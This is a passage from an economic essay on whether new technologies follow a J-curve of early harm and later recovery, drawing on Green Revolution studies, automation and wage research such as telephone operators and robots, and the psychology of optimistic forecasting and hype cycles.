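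Hazell and Ramasamy argue that the critics did their research too soon, ignored the benefit of cheap food and overlooked jobs created outside farming. They also think the critics blamed the seeds for the effects of population growth and tractors. Osmani (1993), in *Growth and Entitlements*, likewise judged the critics' predictions too gloomy. Breeders later released varieties better suited to small farms, and governments improved small farmers' access to credit and supplies. Hazell and Ramasamy suggest that these changes may have been a response to the criticism, in which case the critics may have helped prevent the outcomes they predicted.

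Pingali reports that women farmers gained proportionally less than men across crops and continents, because women had less access to land, credit and other resources, and agricultural advisers dealt mostly with men. Women with the same resources as men were just as efficient.

### National income

Gollin and colleagues estimated the effect on whole economies in two steps. The first uses the dates when research centres released new varieties: 1965 for wheat, 1966 for rice and maize, 1979 for barley and 1984 for cassava. Across 90 developing countries, they compared yields of crops that had new varieties with yields of other crops in the same country and year. This removes the effect of anything that helped all of a country's crops equally, such as good weather or better roads. Yields of cereals with new varieties grew about 1.3 percentage points a year faster than yields of crops without them.

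In the second step, they weighted each crop's gain by its share of the country's farm output before the new varieties arrived:

GR = Σ (yield with new varieties ÷ yield without them) × (crop's original share of output)

Suppose rice made up 60% of output and cassava 40%, and new varieties raised rice yields by 50% and cassava yields by 10%. Then GR is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 1.1 = 1.34, a gain of 34%. By this measure, the average country had gained 44% by 2010.

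Before 1965, countries that specialised in wheat, rice and maize grew about as fast as other developing countries. About ten years later they began to grow faster. The main estimate is

increase in log income per head = 2.75 × log GR × original share of workers in farming

For a country where GR is 1.44 and 70% of workers farmed, this gives 2.75 × 0.365 × 0.7 = 0.70, so income roughly doubles. Income rose by more than yields partly because people left farming for more productive work. Women also had fewer children, so a larger share of the population was of working age, which accounts for about a fifth of the effect.

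On these figures, income per head across the developing world in 2010 would have been 51% lower without the Green Revolution. Gollin and colleagues call this comparison somewhat implausible, because someone else would probably have bred better crops eventually. They prefer to consider a ten-year delay, which they estimate would have reduced income per head in 2010 by 17%.

Even 17% may be too high, because many rice-growing countries are in East and South-East Asia, where exports and industry also grew quickly for other reasons. The estimates show a positive effect for wheat, rice and maize separately, so that growth is unlikely to explain the whole result but could explain some of it. The calculation also leaves out environmental damage.

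### Infant deaths

Von der Goltz, Dar and colleagues (*Health Impacts of the Green Revolution*, 2020) mapped the spread of modern crop varieties and compared it with the survival of more than 600,000 children born in 37 developing countries. They estimate that the new crops reduced infant mortality by 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points from a baseline of 18%. UC San Diego's *Green Revolution Saved Over 100 Million Infant Lives in Developing World* puts this at 3 to 6 million fewer infant deaths a year by 2000, with larger gains for boys and poor households.

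In India, infant deaths fell from 164 per 1,000 births in 1960 to 67 in 2000, but vaccines, clinics and schooling could explain much of the fall. Bharadwaj, Fenske, Mirza and Kala (2018) therefore compared districts where the new crop varieties spread at different rates. They also compared children of the same mother, which rules out explanations based on lasting differences between families, such as the mother's education. In both comparisons, the new varieties were associated with fewer infant deaths, and the reduction was larger for rural, low-caste and male children.

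Fertiliser helped to feed some children but harmed others when it reached rivers and wells. Indian farmers apply it at particular times in the growing season, which differ between states, so the amount in the water varies by month and place. Brainerd and Menon (2014), in *Seasonal effects of water quality*, used this variation to compare children whose mothers were exposed to more or less fertiliser. IGC's *The Unintended Child Health Consequences of the Green Revolution in India* reports that exposure in the month after conception made a baby more likely to die within a month of birth and had lasting effects on the health of those who survived.

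The two findings are compatible. Von der Goltz and colleagues measured the overall effect of the new crops on infant mortality, including any harm from local fertiliser pollution, and found that mortality still fell. But the families who drank the polluted water were not always the ones who ate better, and a comparison based on where the crops grew could miss pollution carried downstream.

### Water, pesticides and diets

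India became self-sufficient in food by using far more water, which severely depleted supplies in many places, according to *Expected increase in staple crop imports in water-scarce countries in 2050*. Groundwater deteriorated in many districts of Punjab and Haryana, the states that contribute most to India's wheat and rice production. In 2009, the hydrologist Matthew Rodell and two colleagues used satellites that detect small changes in gravity to estimate that these two states and neighbouring Rajasthan had lost about 109 cubic kilometres of groundwater in six years.

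Even if farmers stop increasing their use of groundwater, an aquifer recovers only when they pump out less than rain adds. Suppose rain adds 10 units a year and farmers pump out 14. After 20 years the aquifer has lost 80 units. If farmers then cut their pumping to 10, the loss stops growing, but the 80 units are still missing. Replacing them over the next 20 years would require cutting pumping to 6 units a year. If farmers keep pumping 14, wells will eventually run dry or become too expensive to pump, and harvests will fall.

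Pingali blames the policies that accompanied the seeds more than the seeds. Governments guaranteed crop prices and subsidised water, fertiliser and pesticides, so farmers had little reason to use less of them. This view understates the seeds' role, because breeders had designed the plants to respond to fertiliser, and the early gains were largest on irrigated land. But policy clearly mattered. When Indonesia removed its pesticide subsidies, insecticide use fell sharply, although its wider programme to reduce spraying later broke down.

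Pesticides also poisoned people. In Sri Lanka, where they became a common means of suicide, the epidemiologist David Gunnell and colleagues reported in 2007 that the suicide rate had risen eightfold between 1950 and 1995. It then halved within ten years, after the government banned the most toxic products, though in 2005 it was still several times its 1950 level. The new crops were only one reason farmers kept such chemicals at home, but the case shows that a ban can quickly reduce one of the harms of intensive farming.

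The effect on diets was mixed. In India, pulses became more expensive and people in all income groups ate less of them. In parts of the Philippines, intensive rice growing destroyed the wild greens and fish that poor families collected from the paddies. *Hidden Hunger in the Age of Abundance* adds that the new wheat and rice contain lower concentrations of essential micronutrients than traditional strains, so a family could get enough calories but still be short of iron, zinc or vitamin A. But Pingali describes how falling rice prices in Bangladesh between 1992 and 2000 let families spend more on other foods, and child nutrition improved. Asian diets have become more varied as incomes have risen, though deficiencies persist among the poor.

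The improved crops also benefited the environment in one respect. Pingali reports that without them, farmers worldwide would have needed another 20 to 25 million hectares of land, some of which would have come from forests.

### Which outcomes followed a J-curve?

| Outcome | At first | Later | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain harvests | Rose within a few years | Kept rising, though yields grew more slowly from the mid-1980s | Gain without a dip |
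| National income per head | Little measurable effect for about ten years | Grew faster in countries specialising in wheat, rice and maize | Delayed gain |
| Small irrigated farms compared with large ones | Fell behind | Caught up in North Arcot and did better in Punjab | J-curve in some places |
| Farms that could not use the new varieties | Lost income where grain prices fell | Some African farmers got suitable varieties from the 1980s | Lasting loss for some |
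| Infant mortality | Fell as the varieties spread | Continued to fall | Improvement without a dip |
| Variety in poor people's diets | Narrowed in some regions | Widened again as incomes rose | Partial recovery |
| Groundwater in Punjab and Haryana | Fell as pumping increased | Continued to fall | No turning point yet |

Only the relative position of small irrigated farms comes close to a J-curve. In North Arcot, small farmers eventually gained in proportion to large ones, which returned them to their old relative position but no higher. Punjab fits the curve better, because smaller farms there gained relatively more than larger ones. But no study in either place followed the same farms through both the fall and the recovery. The evidence for the fall comes mostly from surveys around 1970, and that for the recovery comes from later surveys, often of different people.

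Small farmers can also fall behind by one reasonable measure of inequality and not by another. If a small farmer's income rises from $300 to $480 and a large landowner's from $3,000 to $4,800, the small farmer still earns a tenth as much, so relative inequality has not changed, but the gap in dollars has grown from $2,700 to $4,320.

The choice of years can change the findings on poverty too. Hazell and Ramasamy cite research by Montek Ahluwalia, who found that rural poverty in India fell almost steadily between 1967–68 and 1977–78. Griffin and Ajit Ghose had reached the opposite conclusion from comparable figures for 1960–61 to 1973–74. According to Hazell (2003), the poverty rate had swung between 50 and 65% before the mid-1960s, so a study could find a large rise or fall just by starting in a good or a bad year. Ahluwalia's period began soon after a severe drought, which makes the new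 seeds look more effective. But the longer record supports him, since the rate had fallen to about a third by 1993.

A later end date can also make the record look worse. A study that ended in 1975 would have missed most of the groundwater depletion. Effects on adult health take even longer to study. Sheetal Sekhri and Gauri Kartini Shastry link the Green Revolution in India to more chronic illness in middle age, which nobody could have measured until the children of the 1960s and 1970s had grown up.

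Few researchers have studied one place long enough to see such changes. *The Green Revolution and Poverty in Northern Tamil Nadu* (2020) brings together five rounds of research in the North Arcot villages between 1972 and 2014. The research began with 11 randomly selected villages, but the last round covered only one of them.

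## Automation and wages in the twentieth century and after

Economists who study twentieth-century automation have better records than the North Arcot researchers had. Censuses and payroll data sometimes let them follow individual workers for ten years or more and compare them with neighbours whose jobs survived.

Twentieth-century forecasters disagreed about whether workers displaced by machines would recover. Around 1930, the British economist John Maynard Keynes warned of "technological unemployment" but called it a temporary phase on the way to much higher living standards. Half a century later, the economist Wassily Leontief doubted that new industries could employ all the workers machines replaced. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, count both forecasts as unfulfilled, which is slightly unfair to Keynes because he expected the problem to pass.

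### The task model

Acemoglu and Restrepo divide production into tasks, such as welding a joint or connecting a call, and ask whether a person or a machine performs each one. Older growth models assume that machines make each worker more productive. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation moves tasks from people to machines, and the displaced workers compete for the tasks that remain, which pushes pay down. But production also becomes cheaper, so firms and customers buy more, which raises demand for labour in the remaining tasks and pushes pay up.

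The balance depends on how much money the machine saves. If the number of workers and the stock of other capital (buildings, vehicles, ordinary equipment) stay fixed, and firms can buy robots at a constant price, the model in *Robots and Jobs* reduces for small changes to

change in wage = (s − k) × share of tasks automated

Automation lowers wages if the proportional cost saving on an automated task, s, is smaller than the share of income that goes to the owners of other capital, k. A machine that is barely cheaper than a worker displaces as many people as a much cheaper one, but it creates little extra demand for workers elsewhere.

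Suppose k is one-third and robots take over 3% of tasks. The wage changes below are relative to the wage before automation.

| Cost saving on each automated task | At first | After other capital has grown |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.7% | +0.3% |
| 60% | +0.8% | +1.8% |

The last column allows for investment. Automation raises the return on buildings and equipment, because the displaced workers now need them for other tasks. If investors add capital until the return is back to normal, k drops out of the formula and the wage rises by s times the share of tasks automated. *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work* lists this accumulation of capital among the forces that offset displacement, along with improvements to machines that firms already use. With a 10% saving, the wage therefore follows a J-curve, although the eventual gain is less than half the initial loss.

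The example has only one kind of worker, who can do any task equally well, so a welder who loses his job can immediately become a designer. In practice many workers can't switch like this, and the average wage may then recover while the welder's does not.

New tasks, the third force in the model, raise both wages and labour's share of income. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, estimate that automation reduced the demand for American labour by 0.48% a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks added back 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, automation reduced it by 0.70% a year, and new tasks added back only 0.35%.

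They inferred automation and new tasks from industry data rather than observing the tasks directly. They attributed to automation any fall in labour's share of an industry's income beyond what changes in wages and capital costs could explain, and inferred new tasks where the share rose. If a few large firms gained the power to charge higher prices, labour's share would also fall, and this method would count that fall as automation. The estimated direction of the change after 1987 is more believable than its exact size.

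### What happened to the telephone operators

Until about 1920, a caller in most American cities had to ask an operator to make the connection by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Nearly all operators were women, and most were under 26. AT&T, which ran most of the network, was the country's largest employer. It then began to install mechanical switches, which callers operated by dialing, and by 1940 these served about 60% of the telephones in its system.

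In smaller cities the company usually converted everyone at once, on a night announced in the local newspaper. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, dated these conversions from company archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. Their main sample covers about 2,850 cities with up to 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 had converted by 1940. The number of young operators in a city fell by 50 to 80% immediately after it converted.

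This is a good test because the date a city converted to automatic switching often had little to do with its labour market. AT&T converted cities mainly because manual switching became unmanageable as the network grew. Lawrence, Massachusetts, converted in 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, kept its operators until 1939.

To find out what happened to the operators, Feigenbaum and Gross had to follow women who changed their names when they married. They used family trees that amateur genealogists had posted online to link about 27,000 operators from one census to the next. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhood.

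Ten years later, the conversion had made operators about 8 percentage points less likely to be doing the same job. Because many women left the job anyway, this was a third of those who would otherwise have stayed. The conversion made operators aged 26 or over about 7 points less likely to be working at all, which accounts for more than half of the jobs lost in that age group. The effect on younger operators' employment was smaller and less certain.

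Those who kept working often had worse jobs. In cities that had not converted, former and current operators worked in occupations that paid about 8% more than those of similar women nearby. Conversion removed more than two-thirds of that advantage. These figures use the typical pay of each occupation, so they don't capture pay cuts for women who stayed in the same kind of job.

A government survey from the time covered 78 displaced telephone operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found jobs elsewhere, in shops, offices, factories and restaurants. Many had been unemployed in between and were earning less than before.

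### The women who came after them

Young women who reached working age after the conversion did much better. The share of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, but the share with any job barely changed. Among those who worked, occupations shifted as follows.

| Occupation | Change in share of young working women |
|---|---|
| Telephone operator | −1.51 points |
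| Restaurant worker | +0.81 points |
| Typist, stenographer or secretary | +0.52 points |
| Beauty parlour worker | +0.12 points |
| Office machine operator | +0.05 points |

The gains almost exactly offset the loss. But restaurant work paid less than switchboard work, and women under 21 were the most likely to end up in it. On average, their occupations paid about 2% less than they would have without the conversion. Women aged 21 to 25 more often became secretaries, for similar pay.

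The finding that employment held up is imprecise. The estimated change is +0.03 points with a standard error of 0.43, so a fall as large as the whole loss of operator jobs lies just inside the 95% confidence interval. The evidence on wages is weaker, because the census first recorded them in 1940. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that pay fell, but they cannot rule out a change of 10% in either direction. Their evidence that other occupations grew is more convincing.

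Cheaper telephone service did not create these jobs, since AT&T usually raised its rates after a conversion. Feigenbaum and Gross also calculate that dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone per year. In the task model, this kind of automation is dangerous because it displaces many workers and creates little extra demand. Feigenbaum and Gross think new tasks made up for the lost work. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries in that city before. A doctor might hire a stenographer to take patients' notes.

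Employers had reason to hire young women for new kinds of work in the 1920s, when demand for office workers was growing quickly anyway. In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment fell after the switchboards closed. It also held up less well in manufacturing towns, where most employers wanted men. So even the next generation's recovery depended on where and when they looked for work.

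### Robots in American local labour markets

The industry defines an industrial robot as a machine that needs no human operator and that firms can reprogram for different manual jobs. Between 1993 and 2007, American firms added about one robot for every thousand workers, mostly for welding, painting, assembly and packaging.

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 commuting zones, which are areas where people both live and work. They calculated each zone's exposure from the industries it had specialised in before robots spread:

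exposure = Σ (industry's share of local jobs) × (robots added per thousand workers in that industry)

If car plants employ 10% of a town's workers and carmakers add 20 robots per thousand workers, the car industry adds 2 robots per thousand workers to the town's exposure. The study measured adoption by the same industries in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, to avoid counting robots that American firms bought because of local trouble, such as a union dispute.

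One more robot per thousand workers reduced a zone's employment rate by 0.39 percentage points and its average wage by 0.77%, relative to a zone with no robots. About six jobs were lost per robot, including some in shops, construction and personal services, because people who had lost factory pay spent less locally.

Nationally, the estimated losses are roughly half as large, at 0.2 percentage points for employment (3.3 jobs per robot) and 0.42% for wages. A robot in Detroit can make cars cheaper in Texas and raise profits for shareholders in New York, and a comparison between zones misses any gain that all zones share. Acemoglu and Restrepo used their model to add these gains back, so the national figures, unlike the measured local ones, depend on assumptions about trade between zones.

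Zones exposed to robots had not been doing unusually badly between 1970 and 1990, before robots spread, and the results do not depend on the car industry, which had 38% of the robots. Investment in computers and other equipment did not reduce jobs or wages. This fits the task model, in which machines harm workers by taking over their tasks, not simply by being numerous. But one robot per thousand workers was a small shock, and most of the change in American employment in the years studied had other causes.

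### Why studies of firms look more cheerful

Most European studies of robots report better outcomes. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in 17 countries and found that robots raised productivity and wages without clearly reducing total employment, though low-skilled workers fared somewhat worse. In Spain, Michael Koch and two colleagues found that manufacturers that adopted robots increased their output by 20 to 25% within four years and employed about 10% more people.

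A firm can hire more people while its industry employs fewer. Suppose two firms each have 100 workers and sell 100 units. One buys robots, which reduce the labor it needs to 0.7 workers per unit, and cuts its prices. It now sells 160 units with 112 workers, while its rival sells 60 units with 60 workers. A study that compares the two firms finds that robots are associated with job growth, but the industry has lost 28 of its 200 jobs.

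Acemoglu, Restrepo and Claire Lelarge found this pattern in France. The 598 manufacturers that adopted robots between 2010 and 2015 added workers, but their competitors shed enough jobs that the overall link between robots and employment was negative. Koch and colleagues also found large job losses at Spanish firms that did not adopt robots. Growing firms are also more likely to buy machines, so part of the apparent effect of robots may be growth that led firms to buy them.

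The argument has limits. Philippe Aghion and colleagues, using a broader measure of automation in French industry, found that employment also rose across whole industries, especially those exposed to foreign competition. The rivals that lose sales may be in other countries, in which case French workers gain and the losses don't appear in French data. A study of a single town, industry or country can therefore miss losses or gains elsewhere.

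German regions fared better than American ones, and none of this explains why, since both sets of estimates cover whole local economies. Wolfgang Dauth and three colleagues found that between 1994 and 2014, robots reduced manufacturing jobs in the German areas that used them most, but new service jobs fully offset the loss. German manufacturers also tended to keep their workers and move them to other tasks in the same plant. Strong unions and works councils may have encouraged this, though a comparison of two countries can't isolate the reason.

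### Wages that have not recovered since 1980

The robot studies cover only one kind of machine, but in 2022 Acemoglu and Restrepo published an estimate that covered all kinds of automation, using changes in wages between 1980 and 2016. They divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and country of birth, and estimated the share of each group's work that machines had taken over. This share was high for groups that had specialised in routine jobs in industries where labour's share of income later fell.

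Groups of workers that lost more tasks to automation had slower wage growth. Automation accounts for an estimated 50 to 70% of the change in relative wages between groups, and it remained important when the estimates allowed for declining unions and rising market power. Men without a high-school diploma were earning about 15% less in real terms than in 1980, so their wages fell in absolute terms as well as relative to other groups.

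The estimate relies on the same indirect measure of automation as their 2019 work, so anything else that lowered labour's share and hurt routine workers could inflate it. The group of men without a diploma also shrank considerably, and those in it in 2016 may have been more disadvantaged on average than those in it in 1980. That would make the fall in wages look worse than it was for any individual. Even with these caveats, a third of a century is a long time for wages to go without recovering.

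The study also helps explain why wages diverged so much while productivity grew slowly. Machines that save little money can still take tasks from one group while the proceeds go to others. In terms of the earlier example, the economy may have had a lot of automation that saved 10% and too little that saved 60%.

### Workers who lose their jobs

The classic evidence on whether individual workers recover comes from Pennsylvania. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan used payroll records from 1974 to 1986 to follow people who had worked for the same employer for at least six years and then left during a mass layoff. They compared these workers with similar ones who kept their jobs.

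The workers' earnings started to slip about three years before they were laid off, dropped sharply at the layoff, and then partly recovered before stalling. Six years after losing their jobs, they were still earning about 25% less than they would have otherwise. Age and sex made surprisingly little difference, and losses were large even for people who found work at similar firms. What workers had learned over the years about one company's products, machines and people was apparently worth little to their next employer.

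The 25% figure does not measure the effect of automation, because these workers had long tenure, lost their jobs at shrinking firms and mostly had to look for new ones in a state whose steel industry was collapsing. James Bessen and three colleagues looked directly at Dutch firms that had invested heavily in automation. Over the following five years, workers who were already at those firms lost, on average, a total of about a tenth of one year's pay, mainly by spending time out of work.

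The two results can be reconciled because the Dutch average includes everyone at an automating firm, and most of them keep their jobs and lose nothing. If one worker in ten leaves and loses 20% of a year's pay in each of five years, the leavers lose a full year's pay, but the average loss across the firm is a tenth of a year's pay. A small average loss is therefore compatible with serious losses for displaced workers, which may last as long as those in Pennsylvania did.

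### Skilled weavers in Lowell

Bessen's earlier research found that even people who got the new jobs waited a long time for higher pay. He studied the cotton mills of Lowell, which opened in the 1820s with power looms. Over the nineteenth century, machines eliminated about 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth. But the price of cloth fell so far, and people bought so much more of it, that the number of American factory weavers grew.

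Weavers' hourly pay rose little for decades, then climbed strongly later in the nineteenth century. Bessen attributes this to the skill the work required, which nobody could learn in a classroom. A weaver had to watch several looms at once and spot a broken thread before it spoiled the cloth. In 1842 the Lowell mills raised the normal assignment from two looms to three, and weavers took time to reach full speed with the extra machine.

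In the early years each mill had its own equipment and methods, so experience in one was of limited use in another. Most weavers were young women from New England farms who stayed only a few years. Employers therefore had little need to bid for experienced staff. Productivity growth alone was not enough to raise pay, which rose once machines became more standard and a weaver could take her skill to a competitor.

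Immigration, the Civil War and changes in the general level of American wages all fell in the same period, so Bessen's account is hard to test against rival explanations. It also describes what happened to an occupation, not to the individual workers in it. Many of the women who learned to run the first power looms had left the mills before the pay improved, and Irish immigrants and their children held many of the later jobs. Britain's hand-loom weavers, whose trade the same invention destroyed, did not share in this recovery.

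### When the young adjust and the old do not

Rodrigo Adão, Martin Beraja and Nitya Pandalai-Nayar model economies in which each generation learns its skills early and finds them hard to change. They argue that the speed of a transition depends on how much the new work differs from the old. Existing workers move quickly into new jobs that use most of their skills. Otherwise, the transition is slow because it depends on young people who have trained for the new work replacing them.

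That wait can be long even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose careers last 45 years, workers' ages are evenly spread, and only newcomers can do the new kind of work. After ten years, at most 22% of the workforce can do it, and it takes more than 22 years to reach half. The shortage keeps pay in the new occupations high, which encourages more students to train for them. The pay gap narrows as those students enter the workforce. An economist who measured inequality after five years could easily mistake the worst point of the transition for its permanent result.

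In a study of robots in Denmark, Anders Humlum estimates that they raised average real wages by 0.8% but lowered those of production workers in manufacturing by about 6%. Older production workers bore most of the loss, since younger ones had time to move into technical jobs.

The burden of automation can fall on older workers or on the young, depending on whether employers dismiss people or stop hiring them. In Germany, where firms kept their existing workers, Dauth and colleagues found that the adjustment fell mostly on people entering the labour market. These entrants had fewer openings in manufacturing, and more of them went to university instead of taking vocational training. The telephone company, by contrast, displaced its existing workers in one night, while later cohorts found other work.

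### The worker, the place and the next generation

After a technology makes conditions worse, they can improve for the same worker, in the same place or for the next generation, and evidence of one of these improvements is not evidence of the others.

| Case | People already in the work | Local economy | People who entered later |
|---|---|---|---|
| American telephone operators, 1920–40 | Older operators were more often out of work ten years later | No clear fall in young women's employment | Similar employment, with somewhat lower-paid jobs for the youngest |
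| German robots, 1994–2014 | Mostly stayed with their employers, often in better jobs | Services replaced the lost factory jobs | Fewer factory openings and more university study |
| American robots, 1990–2007 | Not followed individually | Lower employment and wages in exposed areas | Not followed separately |
| Lowell power-loom weavers | Little growth in pay for decades | More weaving jobs | Higher pay later in the century |

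The first row shows most clearly why relying on averages can mislead. Someone who looked only at young women's employment in a converted city would conclude that automation had done no harm, because the census counted a new 19-year-old secretary as working but no longer counted a 40-year-old former operator. Local figures also missed what later happened to operators who left converted cities, and older operators were more likely to leave.

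A place can also decline while its former residents recover elsewhere. If half of a town's displaced workers move away and find good jobs, the town's statistics cover only those who stayed. Acemoglu and Restrepo measure commuting zones at different dates, when the residents are different, so their results do not show how many individuals were permanently worse off.

Growth in secretarial work is good evidence that the next cohort will find jobs, but little evidence of how a 45-year-old operator will fare. Her prospects are better judged by whether employers retrain people like her and by what happened to similar workers who had to start again. In the Pennsylvania and telephone studies, such workers had not caught up on average with those who kept their jobs, even after six to ten years.

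## How to tell a well-founded recovery forecast from wishful thinking

An optimist could have promised a displaced telephone operator in the 1920s that she would soon have a job as good as her old one, or promised a company in 1989 that its disappointing computers would soon pay off. The optimist could have supported either promise with earlier cases of improvement, but the one about computers had a much better basis. Understanding how false forecasts arise and why they persist helps us tell them from well-founded ones before anyone knows the outcome.

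### Wanting an outcome and expecting it

Before the American presidential election of 1932, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters and 73% of Herbert Hoover's expected their own candidate to win. Wishful thinking could explain this, but as Krizan and Windschitl point out in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (2007), a review of experiments, such figures don't prove that hope causes expectations. Some voters may back a candidate because he looks like the winner.

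Experimenters get around this problem by deciding which outcome people will want. In a 1951 study, children drew from packs of cards, and a picture card sometimes won them a point and sometimes lost them one. When only a tenth of the cards were pictures, almost half of the children expected to draw one if it would win a point, and none did if it would lose a point. Undergraduates showed the same effect, but it was much smaller. Pooling 12 samples of adults, Krizan and Windschitl found that the odds of predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high when people wanted it as when they did not. So if half of a group would predict an unwanted outcome, about 69% would predict it if they wanted it.

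When experimenters asked how likely the outcome was, instead of whether it would happen, the effect vanished in nine samples from games of chance. In five samples involving more realistic events, desire raised people's estimates slightly, by 0.2 standard deviations. *The desirability bias in predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2010) reports five experiments that support an explanation called biased guessing. Someone asked to predict a toss-up has to guess, and may as well guess the result they want, even if they know the odds are even.

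A prize of a few points or dollars may be too small to make people hope as they do about their health or savings. *Hope Over Experience* (Massey, Simmons and Armor, 2011) therefore studied fans of American professional football, who care a great deal about whether their team wins. Each week of the 17-week 2008 season, the fans predicted the coming games and could earn up to $3.50 for accuracy. The 386 fans who completed at least 14 weeks picked their favourite team to win 69% of the time, but those teams won 50% of their games.

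In the study by Massey and colleagues, fans got better over the season at telling which games their team would win, yet they were as optimistic after four months as after four weeks. Good teams having more fans does not explain this bias, which shrank only from 19 to 16 percentage points after the researchers allowed for each team's strength and how well the fan knew it. The bias was largest in close games. When a team had an even chance of winning, its fans picked it about 70% of the time. Evidence about the future of a new technology is usually at least as ambiguous as evidence about a close game.

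In *Is optimism real?* (2012), Simmons and Massey tested whether fans who pick their own team believe it will win or are just being loyal. They offered fans either $5 or $50 for correctly predicting a single game. Fans were still optimistic about their own team when offered $50, and optimism was also strong among those whose later answers suggested that they believed their predictions.

The fans in the football studies all named winners rather than estimating probabilities, so these studies don't contradict the weak results for probabilities in the older experiments. It is therefore better to ask a forecaster how likely a recovery is than whether one will come. Krizan and Windschitl also suggest that people restrain their optimism when they expect someone to check their predictions, which nobody can do if a recovery forecast has no date.

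### The timing excuse

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting predictions from experts on politics and economics. When the experts were 90% confident that something would happen, it happened only about 70% of the time, as he told Knowledge at Wharton in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*.

In his 2005 book, Tetlock lists the ways experts explained their failed forecasts. Some said the event had almost happened, or that an unforeseeable shock had prevented it. Others said they had been wrong only about the timing, and that what they predicted would still happen. Experts who had been wrong found such arguments more persuasive than experts who had been right did.

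Tetlock asked some forecasters in advance how much a given outcome would change their minds. When that outcome occurred and counted against their views, they typically changed their minds much less than they had said they would.

Forecasters who say that a recovery is coming later than they predicted are sometimes right. A forecaster who said in 1985 that computers would raise national productivity within five years, and who extended the deadline by ten years in 1990, would have been right the second time. But the five years without the predicted rise were still evidence against the forecast, and an honest forecaster would have become less confident.

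### Honest optimism and deliberate misstatement

Some forecasters don't believe their own forecasts. Flyvbjerg, a professor of planning, and his colleagues compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. The estimates were systematically too low, and the researchers concluded that lying explained this better than error did. Honest errors should make some estimates too high and others too low, and forecasters should learn from them, but overruns had stayed high for 70 years. A traffic forecaster describes in ENR, a construction magazine, how ministers press their advisers, the advisers press the consultants, and the forecasts "get 'talked up'".

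The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo blamed bad business forecasts mostly on sincere overoptimism. Flyvbjerg replied in *Delusions of Success* (2003) that this explanation works mainly where political pressure is slight. In *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022), he proposes that bias is usually honest in small projects and mainly political in large ones that matter to top management, though the two can occur together.

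He has a stronger case that the estimates are biased than that the forecasters lied. *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* (Forster, 2018) reports on critics who think that delusion and deception have both been blamed too much. Selection can also make honest forecasts look biased. Suppose two projects will each cost $100 million, and honest planners are equally likely to estimate $80 million or $120 million for each. A government that builds the cheaper-looking project will choose an $80 million estimate three times out of four. The estimates for the projects it builds then average $90 million, even though the planners were unbiased. Journalists and investors select technology forecasts in a similar way, by repeating the most exciting ones.

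Honest optimism and lying need different remedies, as Flyvbjerg argues in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013). Honest optimists may improve if they look at a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely an outcome is. If half of comparable rail lines ran more than 40% over budget, a planner who estimates $1 billion would need to budget $1.4 billion for an even chance of staying within it. A forecaster who is lying already knows the estimate is too low, so penalties or an independent forecast will help more.

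Britain made such comparisons compulsory. In *Too many public works built on rosy scenarios*, Postrel quotes Flyvbjerg as saying that the government stopped several projects when it saw the new figures. This shows that the method changes decisions, but we can't tell whether the stopped projects would have run over budget, because nobody built them.

A company whose technology has not yet paid off has a reason to call its losses the bottom of a J-curve. According to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), people use hype to persuade others that a technological change is both desirable and inevitable, which always benefits some at the expense of others. But people with something to sell are sometimes right, so a forecaster's motive is only a reason to check the forecast more carefully.

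### How often technologies leave the trough

Promoters of a disappointing technology often cite the hype cycle, a diagram that the research firm Gartner has published since 1995. It shows expectations rising to a peak, dropping into a "trough of disillusionment", and climbing again as people learn what the technology is good for. Because the diagram plots expectations, the trough need not involve any fall in output or wages. Gartner says the recovery starts when early adopters see benefits, and warns that some innovations "fall off along the way".

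For *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed old hype cycle diagrams. Among the technologies on the first diagram, object-oriented programming became routine, emergent computing disappeared, and speech recognition took decades longer than expected. Mullany counted more than 200 technologies over the 20 years. Only a handful followed the whole curve, and more than 50 appeared in a single year and never again. *Worth Reading* (2020), a network engineer's summary, adds another of his conclusions, that people failed to notice major technologies even as they became mainstream. The blogger David Gerard gives the example of the smartphone, which first appeared on the diagrams in 2006, already on the way up, without ever having been shown at a peak or in a trough.

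The Economist estimated in 2024 that six in ten technologies that enter the trough of the hype cycle never rise again. On that estimate, a technology in the trough has slightly worse than even odds of recovering. The figure is rough, because a technology that disappears from the hype cycle chart may have succeeded under another name. Technologies can also skip the trough. Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?* describes a study in which interest in generative AI kept growing when the hype cycle would have predicted a fall.

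### What lists of J-curves leave out

Steam engines, electric motors and computers are famous because they succeeded. Passenger airships and supersonic airliners also had difficult early years, but they never recovered, and writers on J-curves seldom mention them. Leaving them out is survivorship bias, the error of judging the odds of recovery only from the technologies that recovered.

Selective histories can make recovery look much more common than it is. Suppose 100 technologies disappoint at first and 40 of them recover. If historians write about half of the recoveries and one in 20 of the failures, their readers will learn of 20 recoveries and three failures, and will think that 87% of disappointing technologies recover when the true figure is 40%.

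General-purpose technologies are a misleading reference class for the same reason. The definition excludes any technology that failed to spread, so a forecaster who uses the class has to show that someone at the bottom of the dip could have known that the technology belonged to the class.

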